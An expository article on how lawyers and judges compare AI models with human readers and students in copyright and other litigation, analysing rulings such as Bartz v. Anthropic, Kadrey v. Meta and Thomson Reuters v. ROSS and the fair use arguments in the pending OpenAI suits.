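# Comparisons between AI models and people in litigation, and how courts have received them

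## How comparisons with people enter a lawsuit

In lawsuits about artificial intelligence, one side often argues that a computer system does what a person does. An author sues a company for copying novels to build a chatbot, and the company answers that the chatbot learned from the novels as any reader would. A rejected job applicant sues the vendor of a screening program and argues that the program judged applicants the way a hiring manager does. Similar arguments appear in disputes over privacy, defamation, authorship and defective products, mostly in United States courts and occasionally in Europe, Britain, Canada and Singapore. Lawyers make these comparisons because a legal rule about people already exists, and they want the judge to apply it to the machine or to the company behind it.

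### What engineers do when they train a model

Many of these cases concern large language models, programs that generate text by predicting which word is likely to come next. The core of a model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. These numbers start out random, and the model produces gibberish until training adjusts them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes how people write books and articles, someone digitizes them, and a company then gathers the files into a dataset and runs a training algorithm on it.

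One step of that algorithm can be followed by hand. Suppose the dataset contains the sentence "The judge dismissed the complaint." The program converts the words into lists of numbers. Given "The judge dismissed the", the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The training program then calculates an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "complaint" a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, compared with about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9.

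For each parameter θ, the program works out how the error L would change if θ were slightly larger, and moves θ a little in the direction that lowers the error:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∂L/∂θ

Training adjusts a model slightly after each excerpt of text, then moves to the next. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 copyright ruling, federal judge Vince Chhabria described a predictive process repeated billions or trillions of times, from which the model picks up statistical patterns. This account of the ruling comes from *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026), a study of copyright rhetoric by a jurist and historian at Leiden University.

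After this first phase, companies usually train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, and build it into a product. Smit compares the model to an engine and the finished product to the car around it. Lawyers often confuse the two, and the difference can matter when a court decides who is liable.

Engineers describe AI models in words borrowed from people. A model "learns" when training lowers its error. It "memorises" when training leaves it able to output something very close to a text in the dataset, and it "hallucinates" when it produces a fluent statement that is false. In July 2023 computer scientists and lawyers met in Honolulu for a workshop on generative AI and law, known as GenLaw, and found that this vocabulary made their discussions harder. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) warns that such words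 are terms of art whose technical definitions "bear little resemblance to human mechanisms". Unlike an actor memorising a script, a training program does not single out the passages that end up memorised. Outsiders also speak of an image generator "memorising" an artist's style, which the technical definition does not cover. Some people in the GenLaw community wanted to replace the human words, but nobody has yet supplied substitutes that engineers use.

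### The form of the argument

Stripped of its subject, a human comparison in court has four steps:

1. People do X.
2. The law permits X when people do it, or punishes it.
3. The model does X.
4. So the same rule should apply to the model, or to the company that made or used it.

If the rule in step 2 permits something, the argument can be used to excuse conduct. For example, a company might argue that it may train on books because anyone may read a book and learn from it, and training is only learning. The argument can also be used to assign blame, if the rule is a prohibition. A manager may not turn down applicants because of their race, so if software decided as a manager would, a rejected applicant might argue that someone must be held responsible for its decisions, as they would be for a manager's.

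Both sides of a lawsuit can use the same comparison. In *Kadrey*, according to Smit, a group of law professors supporting the authors agreed with the AI companies that training resembles human learning (step 3) but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that people learn from books constantly, and that wanting to learn has never been enough to excuse copying one. The professors and the companies disagreed about which rule for human learners belongs at step 2, the freedom to read or the duty to obtain the book lawfully.

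Lawyers used comparisons to argue about technology long before chatbots. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2017) describes a dispute over whether the police need a warrant to read email. The US Department of Justice compared an email to a postcard, which carries no reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment because everyone in the delivery chain can read it. The competing comparison was to a sealed letter. Some courts accepted the postcard comparison and gave email less protection. Calo also notes that the Federal Aviation Administration classed delivery drones as aircraft and severely restricted them, but would have had no jurisdiction if it had likened them to carrier pigeons.

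The usual alternative to comparing an AI model with a person is comparing it with a tool. A tool has no rights or duties, so a court that treats the model as one looks for the person who made or used it. Richards and Smart (2016), in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, argue that courts should reject "at all costs" the idea that robots are just like people, which they call the Android Fallacy. Calo reports that Richards and Smart prefer to treat robots as programmable tools. But calling something a tool is also a comparison, and it affects which legal rules apply. People who seek copyright in AI-generated pictures compare the generator to a camera because the law already treats a photographer as an author.

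### Judges and robots before language models

American judges were comparing people with machines decades before anyone sued over a chatbot, mostly to describe people rather than machines. Calo searched the legal database Westlaw for rulings whose headnotes (short summaries of legal points written by the publisher's editors) contained the word "robot", and set aside the cases that involved a real one. In the remaining cases, "robot" nearly always meant a person without discretion. In *Allen v. State* (1973), a man convicted of murder complained that the judge's facial expressions had prejudiced the jury. The Supreme Court of Alabama answered that a trial judge is "a human being, not an automaton or a robot". Immigration courts have held "robotic" testimony against asylum seekers, treating it as a sign that the story was rehearsed.

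In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a Missouri court compared a driver to a robot and moved the blame from her to her passenger. A teenager named John let his date, Kathryn, drive his father's car, although she did not know how. He told her to turn, then corrected himself, and she crashed. The court reasoned that she had steered on his commands, as a robot would, so "if it were negligence, it was John's and not hers". Calo doubts that a court of the 1950s would have written this about a young man, which seems fair, since Kathryn did press the pedals. The case also illustrates the assumption behind comparisons with a tool, that whoever controls something with no will of its own is responsible for what it does.

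Courts have also ruled on real robots. In 1987 a Maryland appeals court considered whether the mechanical singing animals at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants triggered a state tax on food sold where there is a "performance". The comparison with human performers took the full four-step form and failed at step 3. The court held that performing implies human skill and the chance of a spontaneous slip, and that a pre-programmed figure has neither. The judges thought the animals were more like a jukebox. Two years later a salvage company claimed possession of a deep shipwreck that only its remote-controlled submarine had visited. The court in that case treated the submarine as an extension of its operators and held that they had possession. The Strauss Center, a research centre at the University of Texas, notes in its summary of a talk by Calo that courts still use the four-part test for "telepossession"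 that came out of the dispute.

Both machines did what people had programmed or steered them to do. Calo, writing before large language models, warned that judges would assume the same of systems that do not work this way. He pointed to Amazon's warehouse robots, which might shelve a Harry Potter book next to children's toothpaste because the same customers buy both, an arrangement no programmer chose. He called such behaviour "emergent" rather than "autonomous", because "autonomous" suggests an intention the machine does not have. A language model's makers likewise do not write its answers in advance. This weakens the comparison with a tool without by itself supporting the comparison with a person.

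### The charge of circularity

Smit sharply criticizes human comparisons in copyright. His main target is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a June 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's training of AI models on books was fair use. Smit reconstructs the judge's reasoning as a syllogism: copyright does not restrict learning, training an AI model is learning, and therefore copyright does not restrict training. He argues that the judge took the second premise literally when it is only a metaphor.

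He then describes a further move, which he calls a "reverse reductio". After describing the model in human terms, the judge applies the comparison to humans, reasoning that if authors could charge for training, they could also charge schoolchildren for learning to write, which would be outrageous. Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, a short version of Smit's article, likens the move to a boomerang and gives another example, a comment by the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz on a British case. Guadamuz had observed that memorising is not one of the acts copyright reserves to authors, since otherwise a person could be taken to court for learning a poem by heart.

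Smit is right that the absurd result proves very little. A rule that companies must pay before copying books into a training dataset would burden schoolchildren only if the law could not distinguish a company's dataset from a child's reading. The judge has to decide whether the law should distinguish them, so the example of the schoolchildren assumes the likeness and cannot be evidence for it.

But Smit goes further and concludes that the argument fails because its premise is a metaphor and untrue. This is too quick, because lawyers often extend rules to things that are literally different. Courts didn't need to believe that an email was a letter to apply rules about letters to it. Cooper and colleagues argue that analogy is central to legal reasoning because it helps lawyers separate the relevant similarities between cases from the relevant differences. On this view, whether a model "really"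 learns matters much less than whether it is like a person in the respect that explains the rule.

The Justice Department's comparison of email to a postcard depended on whether those who carry the message can read it without opening anything, because that is why a postcard is not private. It didn't matter that email has no stamp or cardboard. Whether AI training is comparable to human reading may likewise depend on the purpose of the legal rule. If the rule exists so that anyone may take facts and ideas from a book, a lawyer can reasonably stress that training extracts patterns, and the difference between neurons and parameters is irrelevant. If the rule exists to protect an author's sales, a judge needs to know how many competing texts one product can produce, which a comparison to a single reader leaves out.

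Smit partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that the judge in *Bartz* may have thought human and machine learning similar enough for the law to treat them alike, but that the judge should then have given clearer reasons. This objection is much easier to defend than the claim that metaphors invalidate arguments, and it doesn't require settling how the mind works. Smit admits that someone who believes the brain is literally a computer would not see "AI learns" as a metaphor. That person would still need to explain to the court why the similarity matters to copyright.

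The objection still holds as a point about vocabulary. In an ordinary legal fiction, everybody knows that the statement isn't literally true. When US law treats an employer as the "author" of an employee's work, for example, no one thinks the company wrote it. "The model learned from the books" gives no such signal, so readers can mistake step 3 of the argument, which needs evidence, for a plain description. Lee and colleagues similarly warn courts about metaphors that make hard questions look easy. Still, a judge can use the word "learn" without basing any conclusion on it. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided a dispute between Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and ROSS, a start-up that had used Westlaw headnotes to train a rival search engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explained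 in a footnote that machine-learning software analyses data "to learn how to perform a task". The court still ruled against ROSS, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw.

### The four fair use factors

That case turned on fair use, the defence to which lawyers most often attach the comparison with a reader. Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together:

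1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use tends to count against the copier. A transformative use, one with a further purpose or different character from the original, counts in favour.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels and other creative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. The amount of the work that the copier used, and how important that portion is.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

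Human comparisons bear mainly on the first and fourth factors. A company may liken its model to a student to describe a purpose, or liken the model's output to the student's later writing to describe a kind of competition that authors have always had to accept. The comparison helps little on the third factor, because training programs commonly process whole works. Outside the United States, the argument has to begin differently. European Union law, as Smit explains, has no open-ended test of this kind, only specific exceptions such as the one for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

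### How much a ruling counts

How far an order in an AI case settles the law depends on the stage of the case and on the court that issued it. Newspapers nonetheless report almost any order as a win for one side.

Early in a lawsuit, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the claim. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If a plaintiff alleges that a program "listened" to a phone call and the judge lets the claim proceed, the judge has not found that it did.

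Summary judgment comes later, once both sides have gathered evidence. A judge grants it when the material facts are not in genuine dispute, so a trial would have nothing to decide. In the ROSS case, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the text that ROSS's contractor had written from them. For 2,243 of them, he concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. Because such a ruling rests on evidence, it is more informative to an outsider than a refusal to dismiss. Other trial judges can still disagree with it, even in the same courthouse, and the judge who wrote it can change his mind. Bibas largely refused summary judgment to Thomson Reuters in 2023, then revised that opinion in 2025.

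On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the partial summary judgment for Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* identifies the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must follow it, but judges in California and New York, where authors and publishers have brought many of the suits against chatbot makers, need only consider it. The court noted that ROSS's software was not generative, because it returned passages from existing judicial opinions rather than writing new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect arguments over how broadly the reasoning applies. Even a trial judge who has just been reversed on appeal keeps some discretion. In a passage that Calo collected for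 its metaphor, one court wrote that an appellate mandate "does not turn a district judge into a robot", since later discoveries or changes in the law may make the order inappropriate.

*Kadrey* contains an important dictum, a remark the judge did not need in order to decide the case. A dictum binds no one, though other judges may find it persuasive. Chhabria wrote that training on protected books without permission would in principle not be fair use if the authors proved harm to their market. The authors before him had not proved it, and he ruled for Meta. In both *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, the judge held that the training before him was fair use. Wolters Kluwer presents the two cases as opposite conclusions, which is true only of their reasoning.

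## Reading and learning: is training like what a human reader does?

Copyright has never given authors control over reading. The US Copyright Act lists the acts that only the owner may perform or permit, chiefly copying, adapting, distributing and publicly performing or displaying the work, and reading is not among them. Anyone who gets hold of a novel may read it repeatedly, learn from it how to write dialogue and then publish their own novel. AI companies want similar freedom for training. But training on a book requires first copying it into a dataset, which only the owner may do or permit. So the companies need the fair use defence, and they use the comparison with a reader mainly to argue its first factor.

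### Literate robots and fair learning

Legal scholars considered this question years before ChatGPT. In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), James Grimmelmann examined lawsuits over copies made for computers to process. High-school students had sued iParadigms, whose plagiarism detector kept their essays to check against other people's. Authors had sued Google and HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, over scans of millions of library books that let the public search the text. The defendants won, largely because nobody was reading the copies for what the authors had expressed in them. Grimmelmann concluded that American copyright law had decided, almost by accident, that "reading by robots doesn't count".

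He found it odd that a scholar who copies a few hundred books to read them closely risks infringing copyright, while a company may copy an entire library so long as only its computers process the text. His argument is often cited alongside the comparison with human learning, but the robots in his article escape copyright because they are unlike human readers.

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey came closer to the modern comparison in *Fair Learning* (2021). They expected judges to become less generous to machine-learning companies, which copy whole works for profit and whose systems might begin to make things that people used to make. They proposed that courts ask what the copier wants from the work. The developer of a self-driving car needs photographs of stop signs so that the car can recognise one, and has no interest in the choices that the photographer's copyright covers, such as framing and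 lighting. Lemley and Casey argued that copying should usually be fair when its purpose is to reach facts, ideas or the structure of a language, which copyright does not protect. They also thought that nobody could realistically license millions of works, so a ban would prevent the use without paying anyone. They were much less sure that it is fair to train a system on a singer's recordings to produce songs in her style, because that developer does want the expression.

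This reasoning rests on the rule that anyone may take facts and ideas, so despite the title, it does not require a machine to resemble a student. The same reasoning would let a student photocopy a textbook for the facts in it, which courts have not generally allowed.

### The reader in *Bartz*

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided part of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* on the basis of this comparison. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its chatbot, Claude. Alsup ruled on summary judgment on 23 June 2025.

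According to Alsup, the authors' side made the comparison first, arguing that training a model on books was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but did not agree that it gave them that right. He reasoned that people read texts and then write new ones. They may have to pay to get a book, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they read it, recall it or draw on it in writing something new. He added that readers have absorbed the themes of books, and their solutions to problems of style, for centuries. He thought that even someone who read all the modern classics for their exceptional prose, memorised them and wrote in a blend of their best qualities would not infringe.

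On the first factor, he found training transformative, and "spectacularly so", as quoted in a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2025). His best-known sentence compares Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", and IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025) put it at the top of its report. He wrote that the models trained on books to "create something different", not to replace them.

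The comparison is a good answer to the authors' claim that they may control learning as such, because copyright gives them no such power over people. It is a poor argument that training is transformative, because someone who reads a novel uses it for exactly the purpose its author intended. If training were the same activity as reading, it would share the book's purpose, which would count against Anthropic under the first factor. So Alsup's finding has to rest on the aspiring writer going on to write something new. It also rests on the evidence before the judge, since the authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books.

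Judge Chhabria did not rely on the comparison to human readers. Two days after *Bartz*, he also found Meta's training "highly transformative," according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), but he stressed that a person does not read a book by guessing one missing word after another.

### What human learners may copy

Six weeks before *Bartz*, the US Copyright Office had rejected the comparison. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress, but its opinions do not bind judges. In the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released on 9 May 2025, it wrote that the analogy wrongly assumes fair use excuses everything people do to learn. A student may not copy all the books in a library for her own education, but has to buy them or borrow lawfully acquired copies. The Office saw no reason to give a computer more latitude.

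The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the New York judge in the OpenAI cases, considered a learner of this kind in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Donald Chickering, a research scientist at the oil company Texaco, had photocopied eight articles from a scientific journal to keep in his office for his research. Texaco subscribed to the journal, but the court held that the copying was not fair use, partly because publishers had begun to sell licences for photocopying. The authors suing OpenAI rely on the case.

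OpenAI cites *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the games company Accolade bought Sega game cartridges, copied the code inside them and studied it so that its own games would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect.

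Chickering and the Accolade engineers both copied to learn, so learning cannot explain why Texaco lost and Accolade won. The judges asked whether the copying was necessary to reach unprotected material, and whether it replaced something the owner was selling. Lawyers in the OpenAI litigation now argue about much the same questions. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers say the defendants' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to generalise. OpenAI replies to the book authors that a useful model needs hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words from many kinds of source, so using whole books was reasonable. This doesn't quite meet the objection, since OpenAI could need that much text without needing any particular author's. But Alsup had already answered the objection in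 OpenAI's favour, holding that if training reasonably requires a great many works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using the next.

The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, argues that a person reading a book makes no copy of it, while training requires copies from the beginning. This is correct, and it explains why AI companies need a defence when readers do not, but it does not show that the defence fails. A computer cannot process a text without copying it, and the courts that ruled for Google and HathiTrust knew that the scanners had copied every page.

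The Copyright Office also wrote that people keep only an imperfect impression of a book, filtered through their own personalities and histories, whereas training involves perfect copies and leads to a model that can produce text at superhuman speed and scale. The point about speed is serious, though it has more to do with competition under the fourth factor than with the purpose of the use. The point about perfect copies is weaker than it looks, because the perfect copy is in the company's dataset, which corresponds to a reader's bookshelf. The model's parameters correspond to the reader's memory, and how much of a book they retain has to be established by evidence.

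Although the Office rejected the comparison, it did not reject fair use. It concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, and that how transformative it is depends on what the developer then does with the model. Moderating social media posts is a very different purpose from that of the books in the dataset, while producing text that competes with those books is much closer.

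### OpenAI's practice exams

The fullest recent version of the comparison comes from the lawyers for OpenAI (2026), who moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026 in the New York suit brought by the Authors Guild and thirteen authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. The lawyers describe training in both mathematical and human terms. They put "learns" in quotation marks when they explain that a model learns linguistic patterns by encoding them in parameters that "function like coefficients in a highly complex math equation". In the sentence before that explanation, they use the same verb without quotation marks, and two pages later they introduce a student as a comparison.

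| The student | The training program |
|---|---|
| takes a practice exam | gives the model an excerpt and has it predict the next word |
| checks her answers against a key | compares the prediction with the word that actually comes next |
| works out her score | calculates the training loss, the size of the error |
| thinks about what she got wrong | adjusts the parameters |
| does better on the next practice exam | records a lower training loss |
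| sits the real exam | measures the test loss, the error on texts it has never used for adjustment |

The answer key should worry OpenAI. In the lawyers' example, the excerpt is "drink red wine with", and the model gives "chicken" a probability of 35 per cent and "beef" 20 per cent. A teacher might accept either answer, but the training program counts only the word in the text as correct. When the excerpt comes from Jonathan Franzen's *The Corrections*, that is the word Franzen wrote next. A school exam on the novel would test whether the student understood the plot and the characters' motives, and she could answer in her own words. Training tests whether the model can predict the author's wording, which is much closer to what copyright protects.

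The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues along these lines. It says OpenAI "consumed the creative expression" in the plaintiffs' books and used it to encode word choice, syntax, turns of phrase and characters in its models. OpenAI answers that no single excerpt matters much, because over millions of small adjustments a model picks up what the texts have in common. This is convincing for grammar and widely known facts, but less so for a passage that appears in the dataset hundreds of times because people keep quoting it. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledge that a model may treat such a passage as a common pattern.

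Adjusting the parameters has very little in common with a student thinking about her mistakes. She can work out why an answer was wrong, or decide that the answer key is mistaken, and the program does neither. This is probably the largest difference between the two columns, but it may well have no legal importance, because no rule of copyright makes a learner's freedom depend on how well she thinks.

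The real exam is the best part of the comparison. A student who had only learned the answers to the practice papers would do badly on new questions, and a model that had only stored its excerpts would have a high test loss. OpenAI says test loss is its core metric for evaluating pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Its lawyers offer this as evidence of purpose, and it is decent evidence, because a company that wanted to reproduce books would presumably measure how well its model reproduced them. But test loss is an average over a great deal of text. Just as a student can pass the real exam and still know some of the practice answers by heart, a model can have a low test loss and still have memorised parts of a few famous books.

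The comparison leaves out how the student got her practice papers. Her scores would be the same whether she bought them or downloaded them from a pirate site.

OpenAI's lawyers compare the model to a student in the factual background of their brief, but they drop the comparison when they reach the first factor. There they argue that authors wrote their books for people to read and enjoy, while OpenAI wanted to extract statistical patterns. Under the fourth factor they go further and call pretraining "fundamentally different from reading a book". These positions can be reconciled, since a model might resemble a student in what it takes away from a text but differ from an ordinary reader in why anyone gave it the text. But the comparison to a person then adds little, because OpenAI would be in the same legal position if its lawyers had only described a machine that extracts unprotected patterns.

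Some of OpenAI's allies in the wider dispute begin with a human writer and extend the comparison to AI models. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML in San Francisco over models that MosaicML trained on books. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, support the defendants in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). They cite Naomi Novik, a fantasy novelist who testified to Congress in 2014 that she had learned her craft by writing fan fiction. They write that Novik "trained" on existing works and then published novels that competed with them. They argue that if the possibility of such competition weighed against a use under the first factor, it would have weighed against Novik's fan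 fiction.

The Novik example counters the argument that a use cannot be transformative if it leads to rival books, but it leaves a gap as a defence of training. Novik needed fair use, if at all, for the stories she wrote with other people's characters, not for the reading that taught her to write. The defendants in *Mosaic* need it for the copies made before their models produced any text.

### Does a model use an author's expression?

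In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025), Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues that describing training as learning hides what it takes from the works. She says training converts a work's words and their arrangement into numbers, and the model depends on that encoded expression whenever it generates text, whereas a person might read the work, form ideas about it and discard the words. She therefore thinks the precedents about search engines and scanned books don't apply. Google's book search used its copies to tell people about the books, while a text generator uses its copies to produce more text.

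The Copyright Office took a similar view of language models. It wrote that they absorb how authors select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called the essence of expression in language. It declined to call training "non-expressive" when the finished model generates expressive work.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag has defended non-expressive use for more than fifteen years, and his argument doesn't depend on comparing models to human readers. Sag (2026) filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* in the OpenAI litigation in support of neither side. In it, he takes the rulings on plagiarism detection and book search to mean that technical copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and does no significant harm to the market. On this view, what happens inside the model hardly matters. Sag dismisses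 as vague the assertion that models "absorb" expressive value, and he would judge them by what they output under realistic conditions.

Suppose a model trains on a novel and never outputs a sentence from it. Charlesworth would say that the developer has exploited the novelist's expression, because processing it made the model write better. Sag would say that nobody has received any of that expression, so the copying has not replaced the novel for anyone. Sag's description fits human readers rather well. Novelists get better by reading other novelists, and copyright law doesn't restrict this unless their own books turn out too similar. But the more basic reason readers are free to learn this way is that reading requires no copy, and Charlesworth can always point to that difference.

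The *ROSS* decision shows that keeping the expression from the public is not enough on its own. ROSS lost even though the Westlaw headnotes it trained on did not reach its users. Its training data also resembled an exam much more closely than OpenAI's excerpts do. The data came from about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and looked at how ROSS's product competed with Westlaw, without asking whether ROSS had behaved like a law student. Sag's test can accommodate the result through its exception for market harm, but the result means that his distinction between communicating expression and merely processing it will not always decide the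 case.

The news publishers suing OpenAI similarly argue that it copied their articles for the articles' original purpose, which was to deliver news to readers. The argument is strongest when a chatbot retrieves an article and bases its answer on it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A user who asks what happened yesterday and reads the chatbot's summary is part of the audience the newspaper wrote for. The argument is harder to make about an old article that was used to train a model and that no user ever asked about.

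### Where the books came from

Alsup's reader might have to pay to get a book, but Anthropic had not always paid. It had downloaded millions of books from pirate collections. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, lists the collections as Books3, LibGen (Library Genesis) and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic kept the files in a permanent, general-purpose library, whether or not it went on to train a model on them. Later it bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

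Alsup ruled on each use separately. He found that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, since each scan replaced a printed copy the company owned. Building the library from pirated copies was not fair use, and he sent that claim towards a trial on damages. The comparison to a human reader did not help Anthropic here, because a reader who takes a book without paying has also done something wrong. Alsup observed that a purpose such as research does not entitle anyone to take whatever textbook they want.

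The parties settled before trial for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as Alsup had retired. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the agreement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them. She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The Copyright Act allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books, so Anthropic had good reason to avoid a jury. Because of the settlement, an appeals court will probably never review what Alsup wrote about readers.

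Lawyers in the pending cases disagree about how broadly Alsup's ruling on piracy applies. He wrote that pirating otherwise available books is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", and he doubted that a later transformative use could excuse it. The Authors Guild quotes this against OpenAI, which trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from LibGen. EFF and Chamber of Progress reply that the remark is a dictum. They are right, because Alsup said in the same passage that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, since Anthropic had kept the pirated books for a general library as well as for training.

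OpenAI says that it had no such library. Its lawyers argue that it downloaded the books only to train models, so the download and the training form a single use with a single transformative purpose. They point out that in *Google Books* the Second Circuit did not examine the scanning separately from the search tool. This is a reasonable reading of the case, but Google had scanned books that libraries had acquired and lent to it. OpenAI has better support in *Sony v. Connectix*, where Sony complained that a rival had downloaded an illicit copy of its software, and the Ninth Circuit still found the use fair. Chhabria took a similar approach in *Kadrey* and judged Meta's downloads in light of their eventual purpose.

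The authors want the judge to assess each act of copying separately. They compare OpenAI's downloads to those in the Napster cases of the early 2000s, in which courts refused to excuse people who got free copies of music they would ordinarily have had to buy. They also allege that OpenAI knew what it was doing. They say its research paper on GPT-3 used the blander names "Books1" and "Books2" for datasets it had been calling "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2".

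EFF and Chamber of Progress object that a rule about the source of a copy would bring good faith back into fair use, although the Supreme Court has been sceptical of considering good faith. They quote a statement that fair use "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". They also use a leading treatise's example of an undercover reporter who lies to get access to a politician's private papers, where the public benefits from what the papers reveal. They warn that the rule could also harm research, citing a study that found at least 64 per cent of large language models published between 2019 and 2023 drew on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that inevitably contains some infringing material.

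The worry about Common Crawl is reasonable, because a researcher who uses a huge public archive cannot check the origin of every page. The reporter is a less useful comparison, because Alsup limited his remark to works that were otherwise available. Many of the novels on LibGen were for sale in bookshops, but nobody could have bought the politician's papers. OpenAI's student would be a closer match, but the comparison does not help OpenAI. If she downloads her textbooks from LibGen, she makes an unlicensed copy of each one, and studying them afterwards does not obviously excuse the copying. This is probably why OpenAI's lawyers compare their client with Google on this issue.

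Sag takes a middle position. He thinks that getting books from "unsavory sources" is not a separate use with its own purpose, so it should not count against OpenAI under the first factor. But lawful access may matter under the fourth factor in some circumstances, because a pirated copy can replace a sale. This would separate the purpose of training from the question of whether the company should have paid for the book. It would also match how the law treats readers, who are free to learn from a book but not to take it without permission.

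Neither judge considering these motions had ruled by early November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment decision in the New York litigation before Judge Sidney Stein. In *Mosaic*, where MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, Judge Charles Breyer was to hear both sides' summary judgment motions on 30 October, but the court moved the hearing to 18 December 2026 without giving a reason, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

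## The schoolchildren comparison and harm to the market

A company that copies books for a transformative purpose can still lose on fair use if the copying does enough damage to the market for those books. Judges consider that damage under the fourth fair use factor, where the comparison with people appears again. Educated people have always written books that compete with the ones they learned from, and authors cannot sue them for it. If a model is like an educated person, the law should treat competition from its output the same way.

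### Judge Alsup's schoolchildren

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use. The plaintiffs had argued that the trained models' output would compete with their works. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would bring an "explosion of competing works". In his view, this was not the "competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act".

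He had a point about what copyright protects. An author owns the expression in a novel but has no claim on people who might buy a different one. Suppose a teacher has her class study a thriller, and twenty years later one of her pupils publishes a better one. The first novelist may lose sales but has no remedy under copyright, because the pupil took nothing the novelist owned.

The schoolchildren example shows that the law ignores some, but not necessarily all, of the losses authors suffer from competition. Unlike the teacher, Anthropic had made copies, so the judge had to consider their effect on the market.

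### Judge Chhabria's reply

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works with a "miniscule fraction of the time and creativity" they would otherwise take. He called the comparison an "inapt analogy" that did not justify "blowing off the most important factor" in fair use.

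The harm he meant is called market dilution, and it can occur even if none of the model's output infringes. If someone buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the human author loses a sale, even if the two books share no sentences. Chhabria accepted that this rarely matters in an ordinary copyright case, because a single rival book takes few sales from the original. But a language model can quickly produce millions of rival works, so cheaply that people might give them away.

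He did not expect all authors to suffer equally. He thought readers would keep buying Agatha Christie's novels, but that a mass of generated mysteries could stop the next Christie from getting noticed. He thought Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* was probably safe, but that lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson were not. To him, news articles and gardening guides seemed especially vulnerable because their appeal depends less on the writer's creativity.

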